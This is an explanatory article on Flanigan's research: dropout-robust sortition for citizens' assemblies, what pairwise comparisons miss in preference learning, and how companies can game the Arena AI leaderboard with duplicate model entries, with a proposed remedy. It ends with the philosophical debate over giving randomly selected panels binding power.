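Their program first estimates each member's risk of dropping out from records of past assemblies, using the same kind of model as Flanigan's 2020 paper on volunteering. It then simulates possible first days (300 in the paper) by tossing a weighted coin for each member. Finally, optimisation software finds the set of alternates that best repairs the quotas on average across the simulations. An alternate who can stand in for several different members is especially useful, and a method that handles one quota at a time will easily miss such a person.

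The way broken quotas are measured affects how much harm estimation errors can do. If the program checks only whether every quota holds, a tiny error in the estimated dropout rates can ruin its choice of alternates. Suppose that one group never drops out and another occasionally does, but the estimates have them the wrong way round. All the alternates will then be stand-ins for people who never leave. The preferred measure adds up how far the panel misses each quota, relative to that quota's upper limit. Under this measure, the extra harm is at most proportional to the size of the error.

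They tested the method on the three American assemblies. For each one, they estimated dropout risks from the other two, chose alternates, and checked them against the people who had dropped out. No method did best in all three, but copying current practice and a simple matching rule usually did worst. The full method seemed best in one assembly. In the other two, a version that gave every member the same risk did better, and in one of those only one person had dropped out. The risk estimates were accurate only in the assembly where the full method did well. The researchers had data from 25 panels but could use only seven to estimate risks because organisers had recorded different features, so better records might help.

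A second test assumed that the estimated dropout risks were correct, which favours the method. In that test, having half as many alternates as panel members worked as well as choosing replacements from the whole pool after seeing who had left. Organisers who now pay for a complete second panel would need only half as many alternates. Even without any risk estimates, the equal-risk version clearly outperformed the two simpler methods.

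The program assumes that people drop out independently, but a snowstorm or a failed mailing can affect many members at once. It also picks alternates without a lottery, so some volunteers have no chance of becoming alternates, and others may find a predictable way onto the panel by lying about their features.

Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) addressed both problems in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*. They select a panel that should still have the right size and balance after some members leave, instead of choosing alternates. Organisers state how far the risk estimates might be wrong, say by 15 percentage points. The program then selects a panel for the worst case, allowing each person's risk to differ from its estimate by up to that amount and people to drop out together, as long as the expected number of dropouts in the whole pool stays the same.

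To make the problem manageable, the program first gives each volunteer a fraction of a seat. It adjusts these fractions to limit the damage from one pattern of dropouts, finds the pattern that would do the most damage given the new fractions, and repeats. Gambhir and her co-authors proved that the average of the fractions over many rounds approaches the best possible answer. The program then randomly rounds the fractions to whole seats, so that someone with 0.3 of a seat has a 30 percent chance of selection. Organisers can set a minimum and a maximum chance for everyone by limiting the fractions.

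In tests on six Australian assemblies, removing the limits that kept chances nearly equal reduced the worst quota violation by 30 to 80 percent of that quota's upper limit. For a group allowed up to ten seats, that is three to eight people. Assuming too much error in the risk estimates usually did more harm than assuming too little.

They compared their program with a version of the earlier method that picks a whole panel. In all six assemblies, the earlier method gave some volunteers no chance of a seat and guaranteed seats to others. The new program also came closer to the intended panel size in five of the six, though sometimes it was still not very close. One assembly was meant to have 49 members but would have averaged about 63 under the new program and 68 under the earlier method.

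The fractional panels usually matched or beat the earlier method on representation, particularly when the risk estimates were badly wrong. Rounding them to whole people increased the quota violations, most of all where quotas were small or tight. Fully calculating the most damaging dropouts was impractical, so the experiments covered only people who drop out independently. There is still only theory on how well the program works when a shared cause, such as a snowstorm, keeps many people away.

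A robust panel is simpler to organise than one with alternates, but Gambhir and colleagues point out that alternates are in one sense more powerful, because organisers can choose which of them to seat after seeing who is missing.

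## MIT and the move into AI questions, 2025 to 2026

Flanigan took up her joint post at MIT in autumn 2025. In computer science her full title is Theodore T. Miller (1922) Career Development Assistant Professor, according to her faculty page. Jarvis adds that she is a principal investigator in the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems. In May 2026 Flanigan announced on her page that two doctoral students, Adithya Bhaskara and Frank Connor, would join her lab that autumn.

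She also belongs to a team, led by Procaccia, that is building a tool for large-scale deliberation. Its other members include Archon Fung, Lawrence Lessig and Michiel Bakker. In April 2026 the team won a seed grant from the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that supports computing research. The institute received 125 proposals from 600 researchers and chose eight teams to compete for a $10 million laboratory, according to its *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026). Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab puts the grant at $250,000 and says its purpose is to explore how AI could extend the scale and reach of Frankly, an online deliberation platform. The institute's original call, *Moonshots*, gave winners six months to produce an open-source prototype, a vision paper, a benchmark with a prize, and a plan for the larger laboratory.

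A tool of this kind needs information about what its users want. Flanigan told Jarvis that she now studies how a question's format can affect what researchers conclude from the answers. Her two main 2026 papers on AI both examine one very common format.

### What a choice between two options leaves out

A pairwise comparison is a question that asks a person which of two options they prefer. Developers of language models use such questions to learn which answers people like, and other researchers have used them to ask which of two patients should receive a kidney. A statistical model then turns the choices into scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, the most familiar one, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

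e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) ask what pairwise comparisons miss when they are used to learn a decision rule, meaning an automated procedure that gives an output for every possible input. Their running example is a rule that decides which of two groups a runaway trolley should spare. A single person may want the rule to save as many people as possible, protect their own family, and avoid harming some social groups disproportionately. Flanigan and Si call these aims priorities. In their model, each priority ranks all possible rules from best to worst and has a weight for its importance, and the weights add up to 1.

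Proportionality is hard to capture in pairwise comparisons because it depends on the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose a rule must give each of two equal goods to either Ana or Ben, and someone wants them to get one each. That person would want the first good to go to whoever doesn't get the second, but a comparison about the first good doesn't specify who gets the second. In the model, the person considers every way the rule might allocate the second good, and the equally strong arguments for Ana and Ben cancel out.

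Flanigan and Si prove that if a priority cancels out like this in every comparison, no number of comparisons can reveal its weight. For example, suppose the person gives equal shares a weight of 90 percent and helping Ana, a relative, a weight of 10 percent. Only the wish to help Ana affects the answers, so a program that learns from them will give her both goods. By the person's own weights, that outcome scores 0.10 out of 1, while one good each would score 0.95.

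The answers can mislead when the arguments cancel only in part. If the person wants Ana to have 55 percent and Ben 45 percent, one good each is still the best available outcome. But leaving Ana with nothing is now slightly worse than leaving Ben with nothing, so every comparison favours Ana, and the program again gives her everything. The same problem can arise when the person wants to help whoever is worst off, or to treat alike two cases that differ only in someone's race or sex.

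The proof assumes that people give no special status to any one way of handling the other cases, but real people may not reason like that. Someone who pictures Ben already holding a good would choose Ana out of fairness, so the answer would contain some information about fairness after all. A standard program would still wrongly treat that answer as a preference for Ana.

### Conflict and indifference

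A person may be unable to choose even when every priority applies to a single case. Flanigan and Si separate two reasons for this by adding up the weighted evidence for both options. If the total is too small, the person is indifferent. If the total is large enough but the difference between the two options is too small a share of it, the person is conflicted.

If both thresholds are 0.2, evidence of 0.45 for one option and 0.40 for the other counts as conflict, because the total of 0.85 is above the first threshold but the difference of 0.05 is only about 6 percent of the total, below the second. Evidence of 0.05 against 0.04 counts as indifference, because the total is only 0.09. Flanigan and Si compare conflict to choosing between one's mother and 1,000 strangers, and indifference to choosing whether the trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. A Bradley-Terry model uses only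 the difference between scores, so it cannot represent either as a separate state. Flanigan and Si prove that it and similar models are the special case in which both thresholds are zero and people can apply every priority one case at a time.

There is some evidence that people feel such conflict. Vijay Keswani and colleagues had interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation, and one participant said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si went through the transcripts, partly with a language model, and found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 interviews. Eight participants showed them on at least two of their three comparisons. But the list of signs was broad and included hedging and self-correction, which are also common when people think aloud.

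To measure the loss caused by forcing a choice, Flanigan and Si simulated people who chose among five candidates with five features each. They drew 40 sets of weights at random and set both thresholds to 0.25. The learning program used a Bradley-Terry model of their answers, but the simulated people settled their undecided cases in other ways. The table shows the learned rule's loss as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst choices.

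| How people settled undecided cases | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The typical decision was therefore nearly as good as possible, though the rule sometimes produced serious mistakes. The error in the learned weights was also 14 to 24 percent of the maximum possible, which matters if anyone takes the weights to show what the person values.

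In another simulation, people could say they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the program's error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale that runs up to 2. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people were forced to choose and 0.34 when the program discarded undecided answers. The comparison favored forced choice, because people in that version answered exactly according to the program's assumptions. An undecided answer is useful because it shows that the priorities nearly balance or barely matter in that case, which narrows down the possible weights. Forced choice did better only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about most questions.

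Separating conflict from indifference hardly affected the speed of learning. Flanigan and Si still value the distinction because indifference shows where a person could easily compromise, and conflict shows where a decision is morally hard.

These results depend on simulated people reporting their indecision accurately. Real people might say "undecided" to save effort, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The gains may also be smaller if a program doesn't choose its questions adaptively. The simulations also tied each priority to one feature of a candidate, so they did not test concerns like proportionality.

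For those concerns, Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly. A program would ask someone to describe in words how the rule should behave, translate the description into formal priorities, and then use comparisons to estimate their weights. It could also ask why the person gave an answer, add any new priority that came up, and reinterpret the earlier answers. This would correct the error in the 55 to 45 example, but recovering the weight of a priority that cancels out completely would require a different kind of question. The program could also mistranslate the description, and Flanigan and Si have not yet tested the procedure on people.

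They see a use for it in online deliberation, where a language model would serve only as an interface for building an explicit list of each person's priorities. Participants could inspect and correct their own lists, instead of having the model infer what they value. They also argue that their results apply to training language models, because that training also relies on pairwise comparisons. But they studied individuals one at a time, making simple decisions, and did not test a language model.

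### Copies in the AI rankings

Pairwise comparisons also produce public rankings of AI models. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the AI models by score. In March 2026, Hays, Li, Flanigan and Manish Raghavan, all at MIT, showed in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* how a company can exploit this system by submitting the same model several times.

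The trick works because the number of votes is limited and the models are close in quality. At the time of writing, the top model on Arena beat the 20th in only 58 percent of their contests. Each copy collects its own votes, so chance affects each copy's score differently, and the company benefits from whichever copy does best. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36 percent.

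A copy also competes with every other model, including the company's own, which can help or hurt the company. Hays and colleagues prove that the extra luck outweighs this effect when there are enough models and enough votes per pair, provided the company has a real chance, but not a certainty, of winning a ranking that matters to it. They assume that all voters judge quality the same way and that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. The weakness therefore exists even under assumptions that favour the current system.

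Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models. The site calculates scores as before, then lowers any model's score to that of the lowest-scoring model its maker placed above it. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1,210 and copy 2 scores 1,240, the site lowers copy 2's score to 1,210. The company has to rank the copies before the votes come in, so submitting a second copy no longer gives it another chance at a high score. The site doesn't need to identify which models are copies.

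Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, a company can gain almost nothing by submitting anything other than one copy of each distinct model. If the companies' rankings are correct, the adjustment also never increases the largest error in the scores.

In their simulations, they treated Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as each model's true quality, generated new votes, and added one to five copies of a model at a time. Under the current system, a single copy lifted some models by about eight places on average in the rankings for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. The very best and very worst models gained little. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the average gain was close to zero, though a few models still rose by up to about two places. The new rankings were also closer to the true order, and lost this advantage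 only when companies made very large mistakes in ranking their own models.

A company may have a reason to misreport its ranking if its best model is closed and a slightly weaker one is open, meaning that anyone can download it. If only the open model could top a list, the company may rank it first so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't lower the open model's score. Correcting the scores separately within each list removes this incentive, but the same two models may then appear in different orders on different lists. Another version ignores the company's ranking wherever the votes already separate two models clearly. It gives the right order once there are enough votes, even if companies rank their models badly.

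The proofs also assume that all models enter at once. On a live site, a company could submit a copy, wait for its score, and place a new copy above it, repeating until one scored high by chance. Hays and colleagues leave that problem open.

### The case for randomness

Flanigan also publicly defends lotteries as a way to build trust that nobody rigged the selection. In the 2023 policy brief, Flanigan and colleagues point out that any selection method gives each possible panel a probability of being chosen, which may be zero, even if the organisers never thought about it. They therefore want organisers to set these probabilities deliberately. A lottery shows that nobody picked the members for their views, and a well-designed one also gives every volunteer a real chance of being chosen.

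Random selection can also represent groups that organisers didn't think to list. If Bruce Springsteen's lyrics had shaped the political identity of 8 percent of a population, a simple lottery for 100 seats would select about eight such people. A lottery among volunteers can't guarantee this, but Flanigan and her co-authors think a suitable design could come close for groups whose members are as likely to volunteer as others with the same listed features. Randomness can also make quotas fairer. In the earlier example, where the quota allows 16 to 20 members who are unconcerned about climate change, a program might choose exactly 16 every time. Organisers can instead require an average of 18 across all the panels the lottery might produce.

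In Jarvis's retelling of the brief's example about AI regulation, the panel might be too young, educated and keen on technology because of who volunteers, not because organisers require technical knowledge. Either way, Flanigan's point is about who should have a say, and the example includes no proposal for AI rules.

She gave Jarvis a broader reason for this work. A political solution works, she said, only if people believe it came out of "a legitimate political process", at least in the kinds of government she prefers. Her claim is about what people will accept, and a fair lottery may not settle the separate question of whether a panel deserves their acceptance.

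### Should a panel have the power to decide?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont believes that giving mini-publics binding power would usually make a political system less democratic. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she starts from the principle that citizens should be able to endorse the laws they live under as their own, because others have justified those laws to them. A panel that decides for everyone skips this justification.

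Defenders of the panel might reply that its members have studied the issue and will decide better. Lafont objects that this would also be a reason to choose experts over ordinary citizens, and to keep an uninformed public from voting in elections. Defenders might instead say that people can trust the panel because its members are like them. Lafont answers that citizens disagree, so a representative panel will include people on both sides, and its majority will not be like everyone. The members also become less like the public as they learn and change their minds.

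Improving the lottery cannot resolve this objection, because Lafont grants for the sake of argument that the panel starts as a perfect sample. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that members' views may move away from the public's, and they rely on a trustworthy selection process to make the result credible. Lafont thinks trust in the process is not enough, because people who haven't heard the arguments would still be deferring to those who have.

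Lafont does support panels that feed public debate. If a panel comes to agree with a minority, that minority has new evidence to use against the majority view. If it agrees with the majority but the government does not, politicians can no longer dismiss the popular view as ignorant. The panel described in the policy brief fits these uses because it informs a political decision. Lafont objects to panels whose verdict replaces the decision of voters or their representatives.

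In *Empowered Mini-Publics* (2024), Shao Ming Lee defends binding panels. Lee argues that panel members remain ordinary citizens, because they soon return to their usual lives and because people who become informed through classes or reading groups don't turn into an elite either. Members can answer to the public by explaining their decisions, and ancient Athens held officials chosen by lot to account when they left office. Lee also accuses Lafont of a double standard, because Lafont's later work defends the power of courts to overturn laws, partly on the grounds that citizens can start a public debate by bringing cases. Lee thinks the same defense could apply to a binding panel that stays in contact with the public.

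The comparison with courts is Lee's best argument. Lafont had already conceded part of it in her 2017 essay, where she allowed that binding panels might share power with institutions such as courts without making the system less democratic. Lee is less convincing on accountability, because voters can remove a politician who explains a decision badly but cannot remove a panel that has already disbanded. Lee also says that people outside the panel have an equal chance of being selected. Flanigan's research shows how hard that is to achieve, since few people volunteer and quotas give volunteers unequal chances.

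The debate is still largely theoretical. Lee concedes that truly binding mini-publics do not yet exist and that surveys have found little public support for them. He attributes the low support partly to their novelty and to low trust between citizens, and thinks well-run panels could change people's minds. If legitimacy depends on what the public accepts, as in Flanigan's remark to Jarvis, that lack of support is a reason to keep panels advisory for now.
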